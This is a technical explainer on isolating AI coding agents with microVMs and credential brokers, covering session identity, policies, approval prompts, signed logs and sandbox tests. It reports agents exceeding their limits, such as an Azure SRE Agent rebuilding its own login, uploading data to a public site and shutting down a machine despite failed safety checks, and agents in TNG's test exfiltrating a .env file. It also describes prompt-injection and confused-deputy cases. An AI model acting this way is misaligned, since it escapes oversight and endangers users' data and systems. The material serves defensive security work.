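AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, written when AgentCore was in preview, warns of the same exposure there, because any code in the virtual machine can get the role's credentials from the metadata address. This is true in every network mode, so restricting internet access doesn't stop code from getting the credentials, although it can make them harder to send out.

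The execution role is optional. According to AWS's *Security and permissions*, a microVM without one can't use other AWS services, and its runtime logs don't reach CloudWatch, Amazon's logging service. A customer who wants the logs can attach a role that only allows writing them. The worker then needs another way to authenticate to Anthropic, such as the per-session secret or a broker that adds the environment key outside the microVM, as Vercel's firewall does.

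## Who decides what a session may do?

A broker has to identify the session making a request before it adds a credential or issues a short-lived token. Otherwise, it might use one developer's GitHub token for another developer's agent. It also needs a policy defining which requests the session may make, and sometimes a person to decide on requests the policy doesn't cover.

### How the broker recognises a session

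Tracekit Box recognises a session by its vsock connection, which an attacker can't copy to another machine. An attacker can therefore send requests as that session only from inside its microVM while it is running.

The proxy in Onyx Craft, an open-source workplace agent, identifies sandboxes by IP address. It looks up each request's source address in a list of running sandboxes and refuses unknown addresses (Desai, 2026, *Secure Access Control for AI Agents*). Unless the host network blocks forged addresses, an attacker with root in one sandbox might be able to send requests from a neighbouring sandbox's address and use the credentials of that sandbox's user.

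A session token, like the one in ZenML's tutorial, is easier to steal because the broker accepts it from anyone who presents it. The thief doesn't get the GitHub token, but until the session token expires, they can make authenticated GitHub requests from any machine that can connect to the broker.

A session can also have a cryptographic identity. Hartman's design uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, and includes the user and the session in each identity. A service called SPIRE checks which machine and process made the request before it issues an identity. The identity can be a signed token, which anyone who copies it can use, or a certificate, which can't be used without its private key. As with DPoP, if the key is kept in the microVM, an attacker with root there can copy it and impersonate the session from elsewhere until the certificate expires.

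*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that creates a certificate for each agent when it starts and deletes the agent's identity when it stops. The agent proves its identity while setting up an encrypted connection, before any application code runs. The platform's gateway then passes the calling agent's identity to every service behind it. By default, Agyn stops an agent after five idle minutes, which also makes a stolen certificate useless. An attacker inside the session could probably delay this, because the agent itself sends the activity signals.

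Agyn keeps most secrets out of the agent's container by putting them in neighbouring containers that run the agent's tools. These containers normally share a kernel, so an attacker who took over the kernel could read the secrets. Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but report no attacks on it.

All these methods identify the session, but none can show whether the agent or an attacker is using it. From minute 12 of the failing-test session, the attacker's requests carry the same identity as the agent's.

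### Separating approval from credentials

Hartman splits the broker into two programs. The policy decision point approves requests but has no access to credentials. The credential delivery point can obtain credentials but can't approve anything. A request to push a branch would go through them like this:

1. The agent sends a signed request that names the service, the action, the repository and how long it needs access. It also gives a reason.
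2. The decision point checks the session's identity, compares the request with the policy and with the agent's past behaviour, and then approves it, refuses it or refers it to a person.
3. If the answer is yes, the decision point sends a signed approval to the delivery point, which acts only on such approvals.
4. The delivery point fetches the long-lived credential from a vault, uses it to mint a token with the approved scope, and immediately erases the credential from its memory.

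Hartman lists what an attacker would gain by taking over each part:

| Part the attacker controls | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's identity, until it expires |
| SPIRE software beside the agent | The ability to submit requests, but not approve them |
| Policy decision point | The ability to approve requests automatically, but no credentials |
| Credential delivery point | Active credentials, within the vault's access rules |

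The third row is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who controlled both the decision point and a session could approve any request, and the delivery point would then issue a real token for that session. The attacker would never see the long-lived credential but might not need it. Hartman says high-risk requests would still need a person's approval, but this is true only if the delivery point verifies the person's answer itself. Otherwise, a compromised decision point could forge that approval.

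The decision point must ignore the agent's stated reason, because a hijacked agent can write whatever is most likely to win approval. "Push the fix for the failing test" would sound just as plausible from the attacker. The broker keeps the reason for later investigations, but the design also shows it to any person who has to approve the request, and that person may well believe it. Persuasive text therefore remains a risk, although Hartman concludes that ignoring the reason at the decision point removes it entirely.

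### Three levels of detail

The failing-test session needs to read issues in one repository and push one branch. If the repository is `acme/shop`, a policy could express this in several ways:

| Policy level | Example | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Allow `github.com` and `api.github.com` | Anything the token permits, in any repository it covers |
| Method and path | Allow reading issues in `acme/shop` and pushing to it | Push to any branch that the token can change |
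| Typed action | Allow one push to the branch `fix-test` | Put malicious code on that branch |

Box's own host-level rules control which sites the agent may contact, but not what it sends to them. A developer can write the list of sites in a minute, but any finer limits have to come from the token's permissions.

Onyx's proxy usually identifies an action by the request's method and path. If it recognises the service but not the action, it prompts the user. Requests to GitHub's GraphQL interface all go to the same address and specify the action in the body, so the proxy has to read the body as well. Git pushes create a similar problem because the branch name is in the body, so a rule that checks only the method and path can't distinguish a push to `fix-test` from a push to `main`.

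A typed action is an operation that the broker recognizes, such as "open a pull request", with limits on its details. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as part of a project's automation, uses this approach. The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it. To open a pull request, it submits a structured description, which a separate server stores until the agent has finished. A later step checks whether the workflow's author allowed that type of action and whether the agent has exceeded its limit, such as three pull requests per run. The same step also removes secrets and unwanted content. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), still a working draft in October, sets formal requirements for this design.

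Typed actions take more work because somebody has to define each one, and ordinary commands such as `git push` no longer work unchanged. Delaying writes until the end also prevents the agent from pushing a fix, seeing the results of GitHub's automated tests and trying again in the same run.

A language model could save some of this work by classifying actions, but it makes mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model read tools' names and descriptions and label the tools by consequences such as spending or deleting. In a simulation, rules meant to block a whole category missed 14% of the tools in it. Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions, which an attacker might well supply.

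### CapSeal: permission for one action

CapSeal, the April 2026 prototype by Jin and colleagues, applies typed actions to credentials. The agent asks for a "capability", which is permission to do one narrow thing. For a model API, the capability might allow only POST requests to one path on one host, with a body in a set format. The broker returns a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and number of calls.

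Each request the agent makes with the handle includes a sequence number, a random value and the time, so an attacker can't record it and send it again. Before adding the key, the broker checks these values, rejects any authorisation header the agent supplied, and compares the request with the capability. In CapSeal, unlike in Hartman's design, one broker grants permission, enforces the limits and keeps the log, so a break-in there would undermine all three.

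Jin and colleagues evaluated CapSeal, though their paper's abstract mentions only an evaluation plan. Prompts designed to reveal an HTTP API key succeeded in every trial with the two baseline systems, which gave the key to the agent, and in no trial with CapSeal. None of the systems leaked an SSH key.

CapSeal's evaluation doesn't show that narrow permissions prevent misuse. It included attempts to make the agent contact a forbidden host or path, or run a forbidden SSH command, but every attempt failed on all three systems, including those without CapSeal's restrictions. The attacks were also fixed scripts run against local test servers, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts.

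### Asking a person

Many systems allow some actions, deny others and ask a person about the rest. When an "ask" rule applies in Onyx, the proxy holds the request before attaching the credential. It shows the user the decoded content, such as an email's recipients, subject and text, and refuses the request if nobody answers. The user can approve only that request or all requests of the same type for the rest of the session. The second option saves time, but it would also cover an attacker's requests.

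Box requires a person's approval for connections to hosts that aren't on the allowlist. The person has two minutes to approve each one by running a command on the host machine, which nothing in the microVM can do. Box allows at most 16 waiting requests and 30 new ones a minute, which limits how many an attacker can send to overwhelm the approver.

Hartman requires human approval only for riskier requests. The broker approves routine ones automatically. For moderate risks, it notifies the person responsible for the agent and denies the request if they don't respond within five minutes. For destructive or administrative actions, the approver must also confirm their identity with a second factor, such as a physical security key.

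People soon tire of answering these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. Only 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care, so the real figures may be worse. The paper also cites a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

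A prompt may also give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything in that script.

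Experienced users may supervise agents by interrupting them rather than approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works only if the user is watching and the harmful action is slow enough to stop.

Showing people fewer permission prompts doesn't necessarily help them catch more excessive actions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group first set their own rules for four categories, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for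 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Some of those unrequested actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, may have been welcome, and none was an attack. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who see fewer prompts will use the time saved to examine the remaining ones.

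Hartman proposes limiting how many approvals an agent can request, enforcing a pause after a run of approvals, and occasionally making a harmless request look suspicious to see whether the approver notices. The draft reports no tests of these measures. Another approach is to approve a whole plan instead of each step, but an agent can read a malicious issue after someone has approved its plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that only one approach was claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions. That approach, risk-adaptive screening, asks about an action only if it seems risky. No production system in the study used it.

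Desai recommends allowing reads, asking for approval before writes, and denying destructive actions. Desai would then make an action automatic once its history shows that it is low-risk and that people consistently approve it. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a considered preference. Onyx lets users approve access to particular apps in advance for scheduled tasks that run when nobody is awake, and this approval ends with the run.

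### Azure SRE Agent in production

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft describe four failures, none involving an attacker, that led the company to redesign the agent.

- During an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read its own harness's code, rebuilt the login process, persuaded a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk.
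- It had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a public text-recognition website.
- It came across a customer's credential in a repository, repeated it in its report and stored it in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third, it recalled a similar case that had been safe and shut the machine down anyway.

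Microsoft moved each agent's code and tools into a separate microVM and put the harness outside. The microVM can contact only destinations that the rules allow. Tools receive handles that work like Box's placeholders but are narrower, because each works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. An attacker who read the handle for a `git push` could at most use it for that push before Git did.

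Several people with different permissions can share one Azure SRE Agent. This creates a "confused deputy" risk, in which someone with few permissions gets a more powerful program to act for them. For example, a user might save an instruction in the agent's shared memory that influences an administrator's later session. Microsoft therefore decides which tools, memory and credentials are available based on each caller's role, before the agent starts reasoning.

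According to Microsoft's account from August 2026, reads run unattended, every change waits for a person's approval, and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft also reports that the shutdown went through a path that the approval policy never checked. It considers the current rule safe but too blunt, because the rule treats restarting a test machine like restarting a critical one. Microsoft is building a separate guard that checks the operation, its target and whether current evidence supports the action. If a safety check is missing, as in the shutdown case, the guard should stop the action and refer it to a person.

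The product's settings can be looser than this account suggests, and the list of rules alone doesn't show whether a person will see a request. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* explains that the product checks "deny" rules first, then "allow", then "ask". A user can therefore skip an administrator's "ask" rule by adding an "allow" rule for one conversation. In Autonomous mode, the system approves "ask" actions automatically. An administrator can also write a hook, a custom check that runs before the other rules, and its approval overrides even a "deny" rule.

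Some of these rules match the text of a command. The pattern `bash(az * delete *)` blocks deletion commands in Azure's command-line program, but it doesn't cover the agent's Python tool, which could delete the same resources. Microsoft reports closing a gap that let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool. A rule at the broker is harder to avoid because a deletion by either route ends in a web request that the broker has to approve.

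Microsoft doesn't say how many actions the new controls have blocked or how often people approve requests. Its account is good evidence of how an agent can fail without an attacker, but weaker evidence of how well the redesign works.

### Keeping a record and failing closed

An attacker who controls the microVM can edit any log stored there, so the record of what a session did has to be kept outside the microVM. In Box, a program called the signer runs on the host. It evaluates each connection before the proxy makes it, each command that the host starts in the microVM, and each changed file before Box writes it to the developer's project. The signer signs each decision and links it to the previous one, so anyone who later alters or removes a record breaks the chain.

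When the proxy adds the GitHub token to a request, the signer records the token's name and the destination, but never the token's value. At the end of the session, the developer can export the log as a file that anyone can check offline. A demonstration published with the Ghosh paper has 102 records, including decisions on seven commands and 39 connections.

To keep the log complete, Box fails closed, meaning it refuses any action it can't check or record. It won't start without a signer unless the operator explicitly chooses to run without records. If the signer stops responding, Box refuses all new commands and connections. If it can't save an important record, such as one of a secret being used, it stops the microVM and records the gap.

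Hartman makes an exception to keep work moving. If the service that contacts human approvers fails, the broker continues to approve low-risk requests automatically and refuses the rest. Hartman also warns that people under pressure may create their own workarounds if the broker keeps refusing requests. The draft provides an emergency procedure that skips the decision point but requires two people, keeps logging and expires after 30 minutes by default.

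Verifying a log proves that nobody has changed the records since they were signed, but the job may still have been harmful. Box records GitHub requests only by host, so reading an issue looks the same in its log as pushing malicious code directly to GitHub. The log also doesn't list the programs that the agent starts inside the microVM unless they try to send something out.

The records could also have been false from the start. In Box's development setup, the signer runs under the same user account as the rest of Box, so another program in that account could access the signing key and forge records. Running the signer under a separate account would prevent this, although someone with root on the host could still forge records. A witness on another machine could detect later attempts to rewrite the log. All the logs Ghosh reports come from the development setup, so they can't prove which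 machine produced them.

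## What do the microVM and the broker each limit, alone and together?

The harm an attacker can do after taking over the failing-test session at minute 12 depends on whether the developer uses a microVM, a broker, both or neither. The comparison below assumes that the attacker can't break out of the virtual machine or into the broker.

- With neither part, the agent runs directly on the developer's laptop, and the GitHub token is in an environment variable.
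- With only a microVM, the agent, the project and the token are all in a guest that has an ordinary, unfiltered network connection.
- With only a broker, the agent runs on the laptop and holds a placeholder. The broker runs on another machine and adds the token to permitted requests, but the laptop can still reach the internet without it.
- With both, the agent runs in a microVM and all its traffic has to pass through the broker. The policy lets the session download packages, read issues in `acme/shop` and push to the branch `fix-test`.

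| At risk | Neither | MicroVM only | Broker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | Exposed | Protected, except for shared folders | Exposed | Protected, except for shared folders |
| Other sessions | Exposed | Protected, except from the stolen token | Exposed | Protected |
| GitHub token | Stolen | Stolen | Not stolen | Not stolen |
| Source code in the session | Can go to any server | Can go to any server | Can go to any server | Can go only through allowed hosts |
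| Repository | Anything the token permits, until someone revokes it | Anything the token permits, until someone revokes it | Permitted requests, plus anything the laptop's other logins permit | Permitted requests, until minute 60 |

On the laptop, the attacker's commands run with the developer's rights, so they can read SSH keys and private files or install a program that starts at the next login. A broker doesn't prevent any of this because it only handles requests to outside services. A microVM confines the commands to a guest that the host will delete, but the attacker can still change any folder the developer has mounted with write access.

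Without microVMs, other agent sessions on the laptop usually run under the same user account, so the attacker can read their files and alter their work. With only a broker, the attacker may also find the tokens that identify those sessions to the broker and use them to make requests as those sessions. A microVM keeps the sessions' files and processes apart. But if a repository token is in the microVM, the attacker can steal it and use it on any other repository it covers, including those where other sessions are working. With both, the broker can recognise each session by its connection and give it only its own credentials.

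The GitHub token is as easy to steal from a microVM as from a laptop. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an article about an open-source agent sandbox, says that an over-permissioned agent in a container or microVM "still holds every key it was handed". With only a broker, the token is safe because the broker is on another machine. If the broker ran on the laptop under the developer's account, the attacker could probably read its memory or settings. For a similar reason, Ghosh decided against monitoring agents from inside the guest, where an attacker with root could kill the monitor or feed it false information.

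Neither the microVM nor the broker can hide the source code from the agent, which needs it to fix the test. A broker with a strict allowlist doesn't keep the code on the laptop on its own, because the attacker can connect directly to another server. A microVM lets the host block direct connections, and the broker then decides which connections to allow. The source code is the only item in the table that neither part protects alone but the two partly protect together.

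In the first two set-ups, the attacker can change the repository in any way the token permits, from any computer, until someone revokes the token. A broker limits what the attacker can do with that token, but on a laptop the attacker may find another way into the same repository, such as the developer's SSH key or saved GitHub login. With both the microVM and the broker, the attacker can make only permitted requests, and only until the session ends, although any commits they push will remain.

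### What 480 permitted requests can do

With both the microVM and the broker in place, the attacker still has 48 minutes of permitted access, or 480 requests if the broker allows 10 a minute.

A rate limit does little against an action that takes one request, such as pushing a malicious commit. It slows bulk copying, though perhaps not enough. If each request could carry 50 kilobytes, 480 requests could carry 24 megabytes, which is more than the source code of many projects. The design in *Caging the Agents* also limits the size of each request. A limit of 5 kilobytes would reduce the total to 2.4 megabytes but would also block many ordinary pushes.

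Separate limits for different actions work better than one shared limit, because the session may need hundreds of package downloads but only one push. Ending the session sooner also helps. With a 20-minute session, the attacker would have 8 minutes and could make 80 requests.

### The confused deputy

Azure SRE Agent faces the confused deputy problem when people with different permissions share it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

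Tymshare had a compiler that recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had both its own permission to write in the directory and the permissions of the user who ran it. It could not specify which of these the operating system should use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of permissions.

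Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, which identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't have passed one to the compiler.

The user in this story never stole a password or copied the compiler's permission, so hiding that permission better would not have protected the billing file. Hiding the GitHub token has the same limit, because the broker will use the token for any permitted request that the attacker makes. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of security in multi-agent systems, lists the confused deputy and token theft as separate threats, of which a broker addresses token theft.

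The problem is harder with agents than with a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a language model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, that authority may pass through several people, agents and services, and that the hostile request arrives inside a document or email. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment instruction, which the agent passes to a finance agent without saying that the task was meant to be read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can verify who is calling but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

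Even if a broker had kept the payment credential hidden throughout, the payment would still have gone through. Stopping it required something outside the agents to keep the read-only limit attached to the task and enforce it.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent may use. By default, none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the particular values it supplies, such as the account that will receive a payment, but developers can add that check.

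Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain carried it out against a simulated payment system. A control called ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on a list that the operator had written. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. That last test used only one attacking model, over 40 rounds.

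The study also suggests how often models would attempt such calls. When injected text presented an unauthorised action as part of the task, the cheaper of the 27 models tested attempted it in an average of 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for flagship models.

ScopeGate works well for payments because the operator knows the correct account in advance. The developer in the failing-test session can also specify the repository and branch in advance, but not the correct code, because nobody has written the fix yet. A malicious commit to `fix-test` would therefore pass this kind of check.

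### How data leaves through allowed hosts

Many ordinary services that an allowlist permits can pass data to an attacker. Some let users publish text or files. Others host many customers, and the attacker may be one of them. Some also fetch web addresses for their users, and the address itself can carry data to a server that isn't on the allowlist.

Ghosh gives an example of the last kind from Tracekit Box's ready-made allowlists. The list for the Go programming language includes a public service that downloads code packages from whatever host the package name specifies. An agent could use it to send project data to a domain of its choice. According to Ghosh, the only fix is a smaller allowlist.

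Allowlists for developers can get very long. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in restricted environments, uses a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. The failing-test session would probably need only about ten, covering GitHub, the model API and a package site. The developer could shorten the list further by installing the project's packages in the microVM's image beforehand, so the session doesn't need the package site. But the session will then fail if the fix needs a package the developer didn't anticipate.

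The broker can also check the contents of requests, at least those it decrypts. Box's checks look for the session's credentials and their placeholders, which are exact strings that Box knows. Source code is much harder to recognise because an attacker can rewrite or encode it. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which describes a system for confining compromised coding agents, reports that two attacks succeeded against the system. In both, the agent was allowed to read a secret and post to an outside service, so it could encode the secret and send it. The paper concludes that scanning for known patterns catches only careless or word-for-word leaks.

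In the failing-test session, the broker would do better to check where source code is going than to try to detect it. Even a perfect detector would be of limited use, because a legitimate push consists of source code. Code pushed to a private branch of `acme/shop` stays among people who can already read it, but posting the same code in a comment on a public issue exposes it to everyone. To distinguish these cases, the broker needs a policy that covers repositories and actions as well as hosts.

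*Names Are Not Objects* suggests two stronger remedies. One is to track sensitive data from the moment the agent reads it and block any request that contains material derived from it. This is difficult with a language model because almost anything it writes may depend on what it has read. The other is never to give the same compartment both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

The failing-test session could follow the second approach if the harness ran outside the microVM. The microVM would contain the code, its packages and the test suite, but would have no internet access. The harness would fetch the issue and call the model, and a program on the host would push the finished fix. An attacker could still try to make the model leak source code through one of the harness's other tools, so those would need limits too. The developer would also have to decide whether the fix was safe to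 push.

### Checking the work that comes back

The agent's work has to leave the sandbox eventually, and the attacker may have altered it. The work may contain files that the developer's tools run automatically, such as editor tasks, or ordinary-looking code with a backdoor.

Tracekit Box returns changes as a patch, a text file that lists what the session added, removed or edited. The developer can read it with the `tkbox diff` command. When the developer runs `tkbox apply`, Box checks the patch in several ways before it writes anything to the project:

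- Box parses the patch strictly, and Git reads it separately in an empty directory. If the two disagree about which files it changes, Box refuses it.
- Git applies the patch to a scratch copy, with none of the developer's Git settings, so it can't trigger any filters or hooks on the developer's machine.
- Box refuses changes to files that affect automation, Git's behaviour, credentials or the agent's next run, unless the developer explicitly allows them. The list includes GitHub workflows, VS Code tasks and `.gitattributes`.
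- The signer on the host has to allow every file.
- Box checks that the project hasn't changed in the meantime, then writes each file itself. It won't write through a folder that is really a link to somewhere else.

The comparison with Git matters because two programs can interpret the same patch differently. Automated testing with malformed input found one patch that Box treated as creating or deleting a file, while Git treated it as changing a file named `dev/null`. Ghosh fixed that error, but Box still cannot undo a partly completed update. If one write fails, Box lists the files it has already changed and leaves those changes in place.

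Nothing in this process checks whether the code is safe. Box sends the signer each file's path, type and hash, but not its contents. A backdoor in an ordinary source file would pass unless the developer noticed it in the patch. It could also run before anyone reviewed it properly, for example if the developer applied the patch and ran the tests.

A list of dangerous files can also be incomplete. *Names Are Not Objects* uses a similar list, covering editor tasks, agent hooks, parts of Git's data and the Python interpreters that projects sometimes contain. According to the paper, if some other tool runs a file that isn't on the list, the rules won't protect that file until someone adds it.

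Box's example for GitHub's automation service limits the harm by dividing the work into three jobs. The first runs the agent in a microVM. The second runs the code the agent wrote, but has no secrets. The third has a token that can write to the repository, but runs none of the repository's code. A backdoor in the agent's code could therefore run in the second job, but there would be no credentials there to steal.

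These checks apply only to changes that leave as a patch. In the failing-test session, the agent can push to GitHub through the broker, so a malicious commit would bypass `tkbox apply`. To keep these checks, the developer should give the session read-only access to the repository and have a program on the host push the fix afterwards. If the agent pushes directly, the main protection is a GitHub rule requiring someone else to review the branch before it is merged. Even then, the project's automated tests may run the new code as soon as it arrives.

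### A test of credentials kept in a vault

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a broker called Corvic Security Vault. The vault stores a record, called a connector, for each outside service. Code in the sandbox has only the connector's identifier, and the platform adds the credential when the code sends a request to that connector's host.

The researchers ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic data service. They made 16 checks and decided beforehand what result would count as a pass.

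All 16 passed. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code supplied no credential. The researchers found no secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and none of the 12 common credential files they looked for. They also sent requests to three websites that send back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a token. OpenAI's API rejected their request for lack of a credential, so the vault had not attached the GitHub token to it. Two attempts to reach cloud metadata services timed out.

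The successful GitHub request makes the other results more convincing because it shows that the sandbox had a working connection and credential. But the sandbox could also contact at least four unrelated services. The vault would have kept an attacker inside the sandbox from stealing the token, but the attacker could presumably have sent source code to any of those services.

One connector, for FRED, failed because FRED expects its key in the web address and the vault was set up to put it in a header. FRED refused the request, and no key leaked. Even when all the credentials are in one place, someone has to configure each service correctly.

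Kenney and colleagues use their five-stage threat chain to show what keeping credentials in a vault can and can't do:

| Stage | Does custody of the credential remove it? |
|---|---|
| A secret enters the prompt, code or configuration | Yes |
| Copies spread to logs, memory and other places | Yes |
| An injection or a mistake triggers misuse | No |
| An over-powerful token lets the harmful action succeed | No, this needs separate authorisation |
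| A long-lived token works outside the session | Not by custody alone |

The explanation given for the last two stages is that an agent with no secret can still carry out a permitted but destructive operation. This is clearly true of the fourth stage. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox helps more with the fifth than the table suggests, because an attacker can't take a token from a session that never had it. But the token would still be long-lived, so it would be dangerous if it leaked from the vault or elsewhere.

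The researchers also used their own judgement, not measurements, to rate eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. Prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, and an over-privileged connector only from 20 to 15. Replay of a long-lived token fell from 20 to 8, which supports the view that custody helps considerably with the fifth stage.

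All the researchers work for Corvic, which makes the vault. Their 16 probes are too few to estimate how often the vault might fail. They didn't test redirects, DNS rebinding or a connector whose service an attacker controlled, and they didn't put a hijacked agent in the sandbox. They say the most valuable next step is to run a standard set of prompt injections against the vault.

### How sandboxes perform in practice

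*AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026 by the German consultancy TNG Technology Consulting, describes a test in which agents did try to break out. TNG built a fake application with API keys in a `.env` file and placed some fake secrets outside the project folder. It then gave agents running models such as Claude Opus and Sonnet a file of attack instructions and told them to escape. The agents could act without asking for approval, so only the sandbox could stop them.

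The agents tried six types of attack, and no sandbox blocked them all. They tried to read the `.env` file, read files outside the project, write or delete files outside it, reach the internet, send data out, and run dangerous shell commands.

| Sandbox | What held | What failed or needed work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox, on a Mac | Restrictions on writing files and gaining extra privileges | Reading and network access were open, and the agent sent the whole `.env` file to an outside server |
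| nono | Isolation enforced by the host's kernel | On Linux, it couldn't block `.env` alone inside an allowed folder, and network limits needed careful configuration |
| OMAC, made by TNG | Blocked `.env` and all access outside the project, and sent network traffic through a proxy | TNG describes no specific failure |
| Docker-based sandbox, made by TNG | Protected the host's files and network, and hid `.env` | The agent had root and deleted the container's whole file system |

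The last failure is fairly harmless if the sandbox is disposable. A microVM would allow it too, since the agent is meant to have full control of its guest. The theft of the `.env` file is more serious, and a separate kernel wouldn't have prevented it if the guest had contained the file and had an open network connection.

Two of the four sandboxes were TNG's own, and the short report doesn't give the settings or the number of attempts. None of the four used a microVM, and TNG didn't test whether agents could misuse a credential held by a broker. The test is mainly evidence that sandboxes differ greatly in what they fail to block.

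In November, Kudelski Security published a comparison closer to the two-part design. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and OpenShell. Docker Sandboxes and microsandbox run agents in microVMs, and all four can give a tool a placeholder instead of a real key.

Other comparisons consider only the isolation. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured how five products separate guest code from the host's kernel, including how much of the host they expose and how quickly they install security fixes. MicroVMs, substitute kernels such as gVisor's, and containers differed clearly from one another, but products that used the same technology did not. Update policies mattered more to users. Fixes for the underlying software were usually ready when a flaw became public, and some products adopted them without delay, but another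 was more than 471 days behind.

Ghosh tested the microVM and broker together in Tracekit Box, and all 13 checks passed on real hardware in October 2026. Among other things, they confirmed that the guest had no network card, that the proxy refused the cloud metadata address, and that a test server received the real secret in the right header while the guest had only a placeholder. When the guest put the placeholder in a different header, the proxy blocked the request. Each check was a script covering one example of an attack. TNG tested its sandboxes with a capable agent that was trying to get out, but Ghosh has not yet done this with Box.

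*Caging the Agents* shows how a company may handle credentials before it adopts such a design. It describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. In March 2026, an automated audit found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file, including a GitHub token and Amazon credentials. A second agent's start-up file contained another Amazon key, and every user on the machines that held two configuration files could read the credentials in them. The company fixed these four serious problems the same day. Six of the nine machines had at most minor findings. Some tokens in project files on the other three were still there when the paper appeared.

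The paper's abstract says the company deployed gVisor, credential proxies and network allowlists, and reports results from 90 days of use. But the paper's account of those 90 days describes ordinary virtual machines that the company gradually made more secure. The company was still planning to migrate to the full design, so the results provide little evidence of how well that design works.

The paper also claims direct protection against nine of eleven failures that Shapira and colleagues documented in an earlier study of agents. The claim comes from matching each failure to a defence on paper, without repeating any of the attacks. The nine also appear to include a case of agents helping each other, which the paper says needs no defence. The paper doesn't match any of the eleven to the credential proxy. In those cases, people got agents to run commands, reveal emails or send messages using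 access the agents already had, so nobody needed to steal a key.

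## How can the real credential leak even so?

Even if the microVM's isolation isn't breached and nobody breaks into the broker, the real GitHub token can still reach the failing-test session. GitHub could repeat it in a reply, the broker could attach it to the wrong request, or a copy could have been in the project from the start. Keeping the token from the agent therefore depends on how accurately the broker parses requests and replies, and on how each service behind it behaves.

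### Services that repeat the credential

According to Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for a broker that runs on the developer's own machine, real services rarely repeat a credential in a reply, but debugging pages and some error pages might. Brokers usually mask any copies they find, but some search more thoroughly than others:

| Broker | Copies it masks | Compressed replies | Partial replies |
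|---|---|---|---|
| Tracekit Box | Plain, percent-encoded, JSON-escaped, hexadecimal and base64 | Asks the service not to compress them | Refuses them |
| Docker Sandboxes, custom secrets only | Plain, percent-encoded, JSON-escaped and base64 | Returns an error if it doesn't support the compression | Returns an error |
| Varlock | Plain only | Passes them on unchecked | Passes them on unchecked |

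Varlock also passes on any reply larger than 2 MB without checking it. Docker's filter works only on requests where the proxy has inserted a custom secret, so it doesn't cover a token stored under Docker's built-in GitHub service.

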